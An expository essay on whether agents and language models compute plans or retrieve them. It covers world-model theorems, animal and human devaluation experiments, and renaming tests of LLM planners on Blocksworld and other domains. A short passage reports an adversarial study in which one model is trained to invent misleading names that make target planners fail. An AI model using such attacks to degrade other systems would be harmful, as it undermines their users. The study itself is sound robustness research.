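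A goal in this setting is a list of things to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists. A cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room, in either order, and then return to its charger. The depth of a goal is the number of items on its longest list. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. If δ is 0, the agent is optimal, and if δ is 0.5, it succeeds at least half as often as an optimal one. The agent must also be deterministic, always doing the same thing given the same history and goal.

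Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can look up what such an agent would do can work out an estimate of P whose error is no larger than

√[2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

The bound shrinks as the agent gets better or manages longer goals. When δ is small and *n* is large, the error falls roughly as δ/√*n* plus 1/*n*.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot hand drops a block in three out of ten attempts to lift it, and a tester who doesn't know this wants to infer it from the robot's choices alone. The tester sets a goal that the robot can meet in two ways. It can begin with one action and then drop the block at most *k* times in ten attempts, or begin with a different action and then drop it more than *k* times. The robot's first action shows which option it has chosen.

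If *k* is 2, the chance of at most two drops is 38 per cent and the chance of more than two is 62 per cent, so an optimal robot bets on more than two. If *k* is 3, the chance of at most three drops is 65 per cent, so the robot switches to betting on at most three. The tester divides the switching point by the number of attempts and gets 3/10, the right answer. The robot never reported a probability, but it could choose well only if its choices depended on one.

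A less reliable robot gives a less precise estimate. If δ is 0.5, the robot may take the less likely option as long as that option is at least half as likely as the other. It could then switch anywhere from *k* = 2 to *k* = 4, and the tester would estimate a value between 0.2 and 0.4. With ten attempts, the goal has depth 21 and the formula limits the error to at most about 0.2. With a hundred attempts, the limit falls to about 0.065, even though the robot is no more reliable. This is why Richens and colleagues say that an agent with a high failure rate must still have learned an accurate model if it can pursue long goals.

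A tester can miss rare events. If the hand drops the block only once in a thousand attempts, an optimal agent with goals of depth 21 guarantees an estimate within 0.01, which is ten times the probability itself. In standard Blocksworld, stacking A on B always leaves A on B. When outcomes are certain like this, the estimate is exact because P(1 − P) is zero. An agent that sometimes succeeds at every achievable goal can't choose an impossible option over a certain one.

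Short-sighted agents are an exception. If an agent only ever has to achieve each goal with its next action, it needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. It would make the same choice whether the best action succeeded 90 per cent of the time or 10 per cent, as long as the others did worse. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can extract even a rough estimate of the probabilities from such an agent's choices.

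They also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents that break the theorem's main assumption. The agents learned from records of random behaviour in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for these agents. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly as 1/√*n* as the agents learned to manage longer goals. This is encouraging for using the procedure on agents that do well on average but badly on some goals, though the result comes from one small artificial environment.

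### A complete table has a world model too

A planner needs a world model in order to search, but the theorem does not show that robust agents compute their plans. The procedure uses only the agent's choices, so it would work just as well on a table that listed the right action for every combination of state, goal and stage of progress towards the goal. The tester could use the same bets, find the same switching points and write down the same probabilities.

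Similarly, a complete set of directions between every two addresses in a town contains enough information to draw the street map. But a taxi driver who looks up the directions for each trip is still retrieving them, and he has no map to help him find another route when a road closes.

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. Their title and their statement that there is no "model-free path" to general agents can easily be read as claiming more. The theorem does rule out a general agent whose choices carry no information about the consequences of its actions. If the agent is a table, that information must come from a source such as programmers who understood the environment or a search program that someone rewrote as a table.

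The objection that a complete table would be too large to matter in practice is weaker here than it is for Blockhead's conversations, because the proof doesn't need the agent to achieve every goal. For each probability, it needs only one bet for each value of *k*. A fairly small table could hold the right choices for these bets, along with the way back to each state from every other, and fail at every other kind of goal. The procedure would still recover a full world model from that table.

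Richens and colleagues conclude from the small number of bets that learning a few simple tasks could give an agent enough knowledge of the world to generalise, in principle, to any task. The qualification "in principle" matters because the small table contains enough information for any task in its environment but has no way to use it for a task it doesn't list. To use it for such a task, an agent would need a further process, such as search, that turns knowledge of consequences into a plan.

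An earlier theorem raised a similar worry. In 1970 Conant and Ashby published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Richens and colleagues object that its definitions let an agent count as a model even if it does exactly the same thing in every state. Their own theorem is much stronger, because the model it recovers can predict what will happen next. But it doesn't show that the agent works out a plan from that information.

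The theorem is also of limited use for ordinary planning tests. In a standard Blocksworld task, certain blocks must end up in certain places, which is a goal of depth one. With *n* = 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no useful bound. The result about short-sighted agents doesn't cover this case either, because a Blocksworld goal can take many moves to reach. To apply the theorem, a tester would have to set sequences of goals and choices between them, and find that the system does reasonably well on all of them.

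### Changed goals and changed surroundings

The results so far concern an agent that faces new goals in a fixed environment. An earlier theorem by two of the same researchers deals with changes to the environment itself. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) covers an agent that makes one decision based on what it can observe. The environment consists of variables that affect one another, and a tester can intervene on any of them by fixing its value or by altering it in a way that doesn't depend on the other variables. The tester can also mix interventions, applying one with a certain probability and another the rest of the time. The agent learns which change has occurred but can't practise in the new conditions.

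If the agent makes the best decision under every such mixture, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the environment's causal structure. This structure covers all the variables that affect how well the decision turns out, and includes which of them affect which and with what probabilities. If the agent's average result falls short of the best possible by up to an amount also written δ, the reconstruction is approximate, and for small δ its error grows in proportion to δ. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find nearly the best decisions.

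As in the later theorem, the proof looks for the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent on a hospital ward decides whether to isolate patients but can't observe who is infected. Isolating an infected patient scores 4 points more than not isolating them, and isolating a healthy patient scores 1 point less. If a proportion *p* of the patients are infected, isolation scores on average 4*p* − (1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 1, points more than not isolating.

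The tester tells the agent that, with probability *q*, a treatment has made everyone on the ward healthy. The advantage of isolation is now (1 − *q*)(5*p* − 1) − *q*, which falls as *q* rises. If the agent stops isolating patients when *q* reaches one half, 5*p* − 1 must equal 1, so the infection rate *p* is 0.4. The tester can repeat this under an intervention that vaccinates everyone and under one that vaccinates nobody. If the two rates differ, the tester has learned from the agent's decisions that vaccination affects infection, even though the agent neither observes nor controls either of them.

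The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions require an exact coincidence, such as a variable that changes how widely the results vary without changing their average. Such a variable would never affect the best decision, so the decisions couldn't reveal it. The theorem also applies only when the best decision depends on the state of the environment, because otherwise an agent could cope with every change by always doing the same thing.

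A more serious restriction is that the agent's decision must not influence the parts of the environment that determine its result. Isolating a patient doesn't change whether that patient is infected, so the ward qualifies. Planning violates the restriction because a planner acts to change the state of the world. In Blocksworld, for example, each move determines which moves are possible next. Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem would hold without this assumption, which they say mainly simplifies the proofs. Until someone proves that, the theorem bears only indirectly on plans.

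A table could also satisfy this theorem. No finite table could list the best decision for every mixture, because *q* can be any number between 0 and 1. But a table with an entry for every hundredth would make only small mistakes in between, and the version of the theorem for imperfect agents allows small mistakes. Richens and Everitt describe an agent's policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, which fits the table as well as it fits an agent that reasons about causes.

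Together, the two theorems help a tester choose which alterations to try. Richens and colleagues compare them and conclude that coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than coping with a changed goal. Suppose two features of the environment always change at the same moment, and one causes the other. To reach any goal, an agent needs to know only how likely each combination is after each action, not which feature is the cause. If someone then holds one feature fixed, the agent does need to know which is the cause, because fixing the cause alters the effect, but fixing the effect doesn't alter the cause.

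Blocksworld has a simpler version of the same contrast. The two-line rule works for any goal but fails when space on the table is limited. Another short rule could handle small tables, and a system might have learned that one too. But it would need to have learned it before the test, whereas a planner that searches needs only to be given the new limit.

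## Experiments on animals and people that change the outcome after learning

A tester can give a Blocksworld program a new goal by typing it in, but psychologists have to change what a rat wants. They let the rat learn an action that gets it a food, put the rat off that food, and then check whether it still performs the action.

### A lever and a food that causes illness

A rat may press a lever because it wants the food that follows, or because the lever has come to trigger pressing regardless of the outcome. Psychologists call the first action goal-directed and the second a habit. A habit links a situation directly to a response, so it is a retrieved plan with only one move.

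In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson introduced a test to separate the two, called outcome devaluation. It has three stages:

1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. Away from the lever, one group of rats eats pellets and then receives an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them ill. After several rounds of this they eat fewer pellets. A second group gets the same pellets and injections at separate times, so these rats have no reason to blame the pellets.
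3. The lever comes back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything.

The rats that had fallen ill after eating pellets pressed less than the others. They had never pressed the lever for a pellet and then become ill, so they had no stored experience of that sequence to retrieve. They had to combine two facts they had learned separately, that the lever produces pellets and that the pellets are now bad. The experimenter controls everything the rats have learned about the lever, and so doesn't need to estimate how many answers they could have stored.

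The second group controls for the possibility that illness makes a rat press less for reasons unrelated to the pellets. Both groups had the injections, so a general effect of illness would reduce pressing in both.

The third stage leaves out the food to prevent new learning. If pellets still arrived, a rat acting from habit could press, get a pellet it disliked, and gradually stop pressing. *Stimulus control of habits* compares tests with and without food in rats that had learned which of two levers to press at each of two signals. Without food, rats given lithium chloride pressed as much as rats given harmless salt injections. Once pellets arrived again, the lithium chloride rats pressed less. A tester who ran only the test with food would have wrongly concluded that these rats had been pressing to get the pellets.

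After moderate training, rats press a lever less for food they no longer want. Adams reported in 1982 that after extensive training, rats could become insensitive to this devaluation and keep pressing. The simplest explanation is that practice replaces a computed action with a stored one, even though the animal, the lever and the task stay the same.

Factors other than the amount of practice also matter. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe earlier work in which rats that had a choice of two responses during training stayed goal-directed even after extensive training. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* describes a form of learning in rats that is insensitive to devaluation from the start. A tester therefore can't infer a habit from the length of training alone.

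### Storing where each path leads

A rat that stops pressing must have taken the pellets' new value into account, but it could still have stored everything else. Mathematical models of learning include three kinds of learner that differ in how much they store and how much they compute. A model-free learner stores a value for each choice and looks it up. A model-based learner stores what each choice leads to next and uses this to compute values when it has to choose. A learner with a successor representation falls between them, storing for each state how often it expects to visit every other state later.

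*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to tell these learners apart. Suppose a castle has six rooms. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which holds 10 coins. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which holds 1 coin. All three learners explore the castle and come to prefer starting in room 1.

The learner with the successor representation calculates the value of a starting room *s* as

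V(*s*) = Σ M(*s*, *j*)R(*j*),

where M(*s*, *j*) is the number of visits to room *j* that it expects after starting in *s*, and R(*j*) is the number of coins in room *j*. From room 1 it expects one visit to room 5 and none to room 6, so V(1) is 1 × 10 + 0 × 1 = 10. In longer problems later visits usually count for less.

Next, the learners explore again, but only from the middle rooms, 3 and 4. In one version, the coins have swapped, so room 5 holds 1 coin and room 6 holds 10. In the other, the coins stay put and the corridors swap, so room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. Room 2 is now the better place to start in both versions, but the learners have not been back to either starting room.

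| Learner | Values after the coins swap | Values after the corridors swap |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Room 1: 10, room 2: 1 (wrong) | Room 1: 10, room 2: 1 (wrong) |
| Successor representation | Room 1: 1, room 2: 10 (right) | Room 1: 10, room 2: 1 (wrong) |
| Model-based | Room 1: 1, room 2: 10 (right) | Room 1: 1, room 2: 10 (right) |

When the coins swap, the successor representation still correctly predicts which rooms will follow, so the learner only has to put the new coin counts into the formula. When the corridors swap, the learner corrects its predictions for rooms 3 and 4, but its stored prediction is still that room 1 leads to room 5.

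In the first experiment, 58 people played twenty games of this kind with sequences of pictures, and rated which starting picture they preferred before and after the change. Their preferences shifted more when the rewards swapped (reward revaluation) than when the paths swapped (transition revaluation), and both changes shifted preferences more than a control condition in which nothing changed. A purely model-based learner would have adapted equally well to both changes, while a learner with only a successor representation would not have adapted to the changed paths. A mixture of the two learners fitted the results best. People also answered more slowly after the paths changed, as expected if they then had to work through the steps.

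In a second experiment, 88 people chose their own way through a castle, and one condition tested whether people simply learn new rewards more easily than new paths. Suppose room 2 has doors to rooms 4 and 5, and a player has learned to go on to room 5. Room 4 then gains a large reward. The doors haven't changed, but the successor representation's stored prediction for room 2 still leads to room 5, so it leaves out the new reward. People adapted significantly less well to this change than to an ordinary change of reward, and about as well as to a change of path. This is good evidence against the idea that rewards are simply easier to learn, though *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* still simulates, as a rival, a model-based learner with a higher learning rate for rewards than for paths.

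According to *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, researchers had traditionally treated both kinds of revaluation as measures of model-based learning. Only one excludes the successor representation. Outcome devaluation doesn't exclude it either, because a rat could store the prediction that pressing the lever leads to pellets and then check how much it wants pellets. Passing the test rules out a fixed response to the lever, but it doesn't show that the rat worked out the consequences step by step.

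Plans can be partly stored in the same way. A Blocksworld system might store the final arrangement that each of many move sequences produces, and pick a sequence whose final arrangement matches the goal. It would cope with many new goals, but if the table later had room for only two blocks, some of its stored predictions would be wrong. Richens and colleagues' theorems are consistent with this, since coping with a changed environment takes more knowledge than coping with a changed goal. Researchers have since adapted revaluation tests for language models.

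### Training people for longer

If practice turns goal-directed actions into habits in rats, it might do the same in people. By 2018 only one experiment had shown this in people, according to de Wit and colleagues. In that experiment, from 2009, Tricomi and colleagues had people press keys for two snacks and then eat one of them until they no longer enjoyed it. People trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but people trained for three days kept pressing for it.

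De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits through longer training, with 304 people in all:

| Task | How the outcome lost its value | Training compared | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock to one wrist | The experimenter disconnected one wrist's electrodes | 2 or 33 trials per signal | 74 |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise in one ear | The experimenter removed one earpiece | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | 72 |
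| Press a key to win coins | After a "stock market crash", some coins cost points | 32 or 160 trials per signal | 43 |
| Press a key for snacks (New York) | People ate one snack until they had had enough | 1 or 3 days | 64 |
| Press a key for snacks (Amsterdam) | People ate one snack until they had had enough | 1 or 3 days | 51 |

None of the experiments showed that more training made people less flexible. In the shock experiment, responses to the signal for the disconnected wrist fell by 74 per cent on average, compared with 2 per cent for the other wrist, and the extra training made no significant difference. In New York, people in the three-day group had each pressed the keys about 8,600 times and people in the one-day group about 1,900 times, yet both groups adjusted to the devaluation.

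These results don't show that people lack habits. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days to form on average, so three days may be too few. They also see a problem with the test, which defines habits and goal-directed control "reciprocally". Someone who keeps pressing for an unwanted outcome may have a strong habit or be poor at using what they know about the outcome. The proposed criterion for plans has the same weakness if a tester counts every failure as retrieval.

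Two later replications also found no effect of longer training. Pool and colleagues ran one at several sites, and Gera and colleagues ran the other with participants in a brain scanner. But most people in both the short and long training groups kept pressing for the devalued snack. Both teams suggested that one day of training on the task is enough to create a habit.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack. Someone who is full may keep earning food to eat later, or press a key because it is less boring than doing nothing. To make sure the outcome was unwanted, they replaced the snacks with money and, after training, made one of the outcomes cost money. Most of the 107 people they analysed stopped responding for that outcome, and longer training again made no difference. Those who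 kept responding tended to be the people for whom the devaluation had worked least well. They found the same pattern when they reanalysed the data from Pool and Gera.

The researchers had not originally planned the reanalysis, and they had wrongly predicted that everyone would form a single goal-directed group. Even so, their explanation is more convincing than the idea that habits formed instantly. As they argue, a habit should be weaker after one day than after three, and a good test should detect the difference.

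Another standard test reverses the effect of an action, so that pressing the key prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that this test did no better at detecting habits.

Researchers have had more success when they looked at how quickly people respond. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, people had to switch between two sets of responses, one of which they had practised more. At response times of about half a second to a second, people with extra training were more biased towards the practised set than those with moderate training. At about 2.5 to 3 seconds, this difference had largely disappeared. Extra practice had left a stored response that people could override if they had time. The same person may therefore retrieve an answer to a problem when hurried but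 compute it when given more time.

### Water jars

People sometimes reuse an old method even when they have time to think of another. In experiments that Abraham Luchins published in 1942, people had to measure out a given amount of water with three jars of different sizes. *Mind the Trap* uses problems adapted from his, including these:

| Stage | Jar A | Jar B | Jar C | Goal | Result of B − A − 2C | Shortest solution |
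|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 31 | 61 | 12 | 6 | 6 | B − A − 2C |
| Both methods work | 18 | 48 | 4 | 22 | 22 | A + C |
| Only the new method works | 14 | 39 | 8 | 6 | 9 | A − C |

People first practice on ten problems that all have the same solution: fill jar B, pour off enough to fill A once and C twice, and keep what is left. Afterward, they tend to use this long method even on problems they could solve by just adding A and C. On problems where the long method gives the wrong amount, they take longer to find the solution or never find it. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* describes recordings of people thinking aloud on the task, in which they kept starting with the wrong jar even as they searched for another method.

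These people reuse a compiled procedure, since the numbers differ each time and a stored answer would be useless. The new method isn't too hard for them either, because anyone who can work out 61 − 31 − 24 can work out 14 − 8. *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy* reaches a similar conclusion about a related task, where people failed to switch because of how they understood the problem and how willing they were to explore, not because they couldn't detect the alternative.

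If somebody answers the third problem with B − A − 2C, that is strong evidence that they reused a method on that occasion, but weak evidence that they couldn't have computed the answer. To find out whether they could, a tester might give the same problem to people who haven't had the practice, or tell the practised group that the old method no longer works and let them try again.

### Rules for altering a task

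These experiments suggest that a tester who wants to find out how a planner solves the three-block tower should change one thing at a time. Adams and Dickinson did this by giving both groups of rats the same pellets and injections and varying only the timing. If the tester limits the table to two blocks and renames the actions in the same trial, a failure could come from either change. The tester should also check that the planner has registered the change, for example by asking how many blocks the table can hold. Otherwise a planner that is still working towards the old task may look like one that retrieved its plan, just as people who still wanted their snacks seemed to be acting out of habit.

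The tester should also keep the planner from learning during the test. A planner that is told after every move whether the move was possible can find a route by trial and error, even if it started with only the old plan. Asking for the whole plan before any block is moved prevents this. Restarting the planner between cases prevents the kind of persistence seen with the water jars.

Finally, the tester should compare different kinds of change. Momennejad and colleagues swapped either the rewards or the paths, and each swap made the other starting point better by the same amount. In Blocksworld, the tester could compare a new goal with a new limit on table space, choosing cases whose shortest new plans have the same number of moves. If the planner handles the new goals but not the limit, it may have stored where its moves used to lead. Giving it more time on the cases it failed would help show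 whether it can work out the new consequences.

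## The same planning problem under unfamiliar names

The easiest form-only change to a written planning task is to give everything in it a new name. Valmeekam and colleagues included disguised domains in PlanBench because ordinary names connect a task to common-sense knowledge. A model might then plan from those associations instead of the stated rules. Their disguised version of Blocksworld, which uses misleading words, became known as Mystery Blocksworld. A later version replaces the words with random strings. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, print the rules for both. This is how picking up a block X looks in each vocabulary:

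| | Original | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | pick up X | attack X | u64y1a9apusmslxb X |
| Preconditions | X is clear; X is on the table; the hand is empty | province X; planet X; harmony | tv30k33pzoulq16w X; af9tse23ljclsqad X; cql4o62p1yeke3ok |
| Becomes true | the hand holds X | pain X | a46zhwykn6jvbabk X |
| Becomes false | all three preconditions | all three preconditions | all three preconditions |

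In the misleading vocabulary, the six-move plan for the three-block tower is: feast C from B, succumb C, feast B from A, succumb B, attack A, overcome A from B. The goal, A on B, becomes "A craves B".

The valid plans are the same except for the names. A classical planner uses names only to tell items apart, so Corrêa and colleagues list the same scores for their classical planners under both sets of names.

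Renaming leaves the planning problem unchanged, but it can affect a language model in ways unrelated to planning. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro produced no plans for Mystery Blocksworld because its safety filter flagged the prompts as possibly dangerous. Words like "attack" and "pain" presumably triggered the filter. Random strings avoid this problem, but they are long, look alike and are easy to copy incorrectly.

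### Near-zero scores and approximate retrieval

In 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati compared models on 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks and on the same number of Mystery Blocksworld tasks. These are the numbers solved without a worked example in the prompt:

| Model | Original names | Misleading words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 0 |
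| GPT-4 Turbo | 241 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| o1-mini | 340 | 115 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |

A worked example helped the first five models only slightly with the misleading words. GPT-4 did best of these, with 26 out of 600. The two o1 models were OpenAI's first reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, explains the collapse of the earlier models by what he calls approximate retrieval. A database returns a stored record exactly, whereas a language model reconstructs a likely continuation word by word, mixing pieces of what it has learned. It can therefore produce text that nobody has written before, but it can't guarantee to reproduce a text it has seen. Kambhampati compares the difficulty of testing such a system to that of judging job candidates by asking why manhole covers are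 round. The question may have revealed something about the first candidate's reasoning, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has studied interview questions.

Since disguised names should hinder approximate retrieval but not search, Kambhampati concluded from GPT-4's collapse that its earlier successes had come from retrieval.

His term covers more than a lookup table, since a model could assemble a plan from several remembered ones without having stored an answer to that case. This makes it a more realistic account of language models than Blockhead, but also harder to test, because it doesn't specify how much a description has to change before retrieval fails. Both a collapse and a small drop in performance could fit it.

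The results show that planning in the models before o1 depended heavily on familiar words. Llama 3.1 had the same kinds of tower to rearrange and full statements of the rules, yet its successes fell from 376 to 5 when the names changed. This suggests that even with the original names, it wasn't reliably applying the stated preconditions and effects. The drop doesn't show whether it had been retrieving plans or working them out from the everyday meanings of the words.

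Valmeekam and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a glossary. They explained in the prompt that "province" means "clear", that "feast" means lifting one block off another, and so on, and suggested translating the task into blocks and then translating the plan back. GPT-4's success rate rose only to 10 per cent, compared with about 35 per cent under the original names. They take this as a sign that the model couldn't combine operations it could perform separately.

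That seems right, but it makes the collapse weaker evidence for retrieval. If GPT-4 had stored plans for ordinary Blocksworld and couldn't find them under the new names, the glossary should have helped it find them. The glossary should have helped just as much if GPT-4 computed plans from what it had learned about blocks. Since it didn't help as much as expected in either case, GPT-4 may have had trouble translating between the two sets of names.

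With o1-preview, the same researchers worried about a different kind of retrieval. Mystery Blocksworld had been public for some time, so the model might have trained on its vocabulary. They made the version with random strings to check, and o1-preview solved 224 of 600 tasks, down from 317. Earlier exposure to the misleading words may explain part of the drop, but the researchers also changed the prompt format, and random strings may simply be harder to work with. The 224 successes are more informative, because the model can't have seen plans written in newly generated strings.

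### New tasks for newer models

PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks are small and public. Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new planning tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. The largest of the new Blocksworld tasks has 477 blocks. The other seven domains involve making sandwiches for children with allergies, painting floor tiles, running a lift, directing planetary rovers, pushing boxes around a grid, tightening nuts and delivering packages.

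Each model received the formal rules and task, worked examples from two other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it couldn't hand the task to a planning program. A separate program checked every plan move by move. In the renamed version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, conditions and objects.

| Planner | Solved with original names | Solved with random strings | Reduction |
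|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |

Even with every name scrambled, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many tasks as Scorpion Maidu, a planner that won one track of the 2023 competition and had half an hour for each task. The early collapse therefore reflected the limits of a generation of models, not of language models in general. GPT-4.1 still failed completely under the new names, but it had solved only 20 tasks with the original names, so a modest increase in difficulty might have been enough to make it fail them all.

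Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 solved almost the same number of tasks with the original names, but DeepSeek-R1 lost 64 of its successes after the renaming, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.

The smaller reductions are less certain, because some scores went up. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 31 of the nut-tightening tasks with the original names and 41 with random strings, and Gemini 3 Pro's score in Blocksworld rose from 35 to 39. Renaming can't make the problem itself easier, and each model tried each task only once, so chance probably accounts for much of these increases. Familiar names may also sometimes steer a model towards a poor method, as practice did for the people with the water jars. Gemini 3.1 Pro's difference of 14 tasks out of 360 is too small to interpret with confidence. The drops for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are clearer, because both models did worse in all eight domains.

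There don't appear to be any published renaming tests of the models released since. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 solved no tasks, GPT-4.1 solved tasks only with the original names, and GPT-5 solved many with either the original or the changed names, so it would be surprising if later models did worse.

### Lost hints

If a model retrieves its plans, its performance should drop after renaming, but a model that computes them could show a drop too, because names carry information about what actions do. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) gives the example of a rook, whose movement a model might predict from general knowledge of chess instead of the rules it was given. In Blocksworld, a reader can tell from the word "holding" that the hand is full until it lets go, but if the word is changed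 to "pain", the reader has to go back to the rules to find out what follows. A planner could use such hints to trace the consequences of its moves while still working out every plan for itself. Without them, it would need more steps and make more mistakes.

Models reason for longer when tasks are renamed, which fits this explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more reasoning when the names were random strings, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words), so some of its failures may have come from running out of tokens. In the 2024 tests, o1-preview took an average of 40 seconds per task with the original names, 83 with misleading words and 111 with random strings.

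Longer reasoning under unfamiliar names doesn't rule out retrieval under familiar ones, though. A model might retrieve its plan when it recognizes the names and compute one only when retrieval fails, as chess programs start searching once a game leaves the opening book. The added time would then come from switching methods. Longer reasoning does show that the model has some way of producing a plan without the familiar wording, and that doing so requires computation during the test.

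Renaming a task gradually gives another clue. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an openly available model from 2024, on 40 Blocksworld tasks. They replaced a growing share of the names for actions and conditions with meaningless ones.

| Share of names replaced | Tasks solved (of 40) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 67.5% |
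| 25% | 25 | 62.5% |
| 50% | 19 | 47.5% |
| 75% | 15 | 37.5% |
| 100% | 16 | 40.0% |

If Qwen retrieved plans by exact match, it would fail as soon as any name in the problem changed. Blocksworld has nine such names, four for actions and five for conditions, so replacing a quarter of them changes about two. With that many replaced, Qwen lost only two of its 27 successes. A gradual decline would be expected if each name supplied a separate hint. It would also fit approximate retrieval, because a description with two unfamiliar words still resembles the original.

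Qwen's overall fall looks much worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but the two tests had little in common besides the renaming. Qwen was limited to 2,048 tokens, and its prompt told it to think step by step yet output only the plan. Gemini could write up to 32 times as much. As a share of its original successes, Qwen's loss was 41 per cent, about the same as DeepSeek-R1's. The gap between the two studies may be due more to the model and the space it had to reason than to Blocksworld, especially since Qwen's tasks were far smaller, with at most eight blocks and ten moves.

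Forty tasks also leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 52 to 80 per cent with the original names and from 26 to 55 per cent with all of them replaced. In a separate comparison, Debnath and colleagues report that the same model solved 30 per cent of ordinary Blocksworld tasks and 35 per cent of renamed ones. They generated the two sets independently, so this isn't a proper test of renaming. But the model scored 67.5 per cent on one set of ordinary tasks and 30 per cent on another, so its performance is hard to measure with 40 tasks. They have no explanation for the second result.

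Qwen always attempted an answer, and its extra failures were badly written or impossible moves. The marking adds a further complication, because any plan containing an action name from outside the renamed vocabulary failed. A model that found the right moves but wrote "stack" instead of the new word would get no credit, even though its planning was correct.

### Names chosen to cause failure

An adversary can choose names that give a model wrong hints, rather than just removing hints as random strings do. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained one language model to invent names that would make another fail. The attacking model received a reward when the target's plan didn't reach the goal, and a further reward for choosing names far in meaning from the originals. These names cut planning success by over 70 per cent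 in some cases, even on fairly easy tasks, and also worked against models with a different design.

A model could therefore be robust over randomly chosen names and still fail over a range that includes names like these. But these failures are weaker evidence of retrieval than their size suggests. Obadinma and Zhu found that the target models showed some understanding of the renamed domains even though their reasoning got worse. A model that looked up its plans would have no particular need to understand the domain, whereas one that computed them could understand each rule when asked about it and still make mistakes over a long plan, because the words are misleading at every step.

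A tester can check a model's understanding of the rules separately by asking what a move leads to instead of asking for a plan. Świechowski and colleagues gave four models the formal rules of 35 games and asked them to predict the position after a given move, list the legal moves, and work out the outcome of longer sequences. They tested each game with its original names and with three kinds of replacement: numbered placeholders, unrelated dictionary words and random strings. Three of the four models did well in most settings. With the original names, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got the next position entirely right in about 96 per cent of cases. If a model can predict the next position under new names but can't plan under them, it probably has an adequate world model for single moves and is failing to combine them into a plan.

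A tester could separate lost hints from retrieval more directly by inventing a planning domain and writing its tasks twice, once with sensible names and once with random strings. No training text would contain plans for the new domain, so if a model scored lower with the random strings, the cause would have to be something other than losing access to stored plans. If the same model's score dropped much further in Blocksworld, that would be evidence that it had been retrieving plans there. Debnath and colleagues invented three domains, including one about carrying supplies to people who need rescuing, but used them only to test predictions of the shortest plan's length.

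### Seeing through the disguise

Success on renamed tasks also has more than one possible explanation, because renaming changes the words but not the structure. In Blocksworld, one condition, that the hand is empty, doesn't refer to any block. Two actions require it and the other two restore it. Anyone who knows the domain well could recognize this pattern under any names, work out which string means "unstack", and solve the problem as usual.

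Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning contains exactly this kind of recognition. Corrêa and colleagues found that it consistently identified four of the eight domains despite the random strings, and never identified the other four. If recognition were the main reason its score held up, the unrecognised domains should have suffered much more from renaming. The results for each domain make it possible to check:

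| Domain | Original names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile (painting tiles) | 25 | 18 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 15 | 14 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 30 | 34 |
| **All recognised domains** | **104** | **97** |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (directing rovers) | 16 | 15 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 45 | 44 |
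| **All unrecognised domains** | **141** | **134** |

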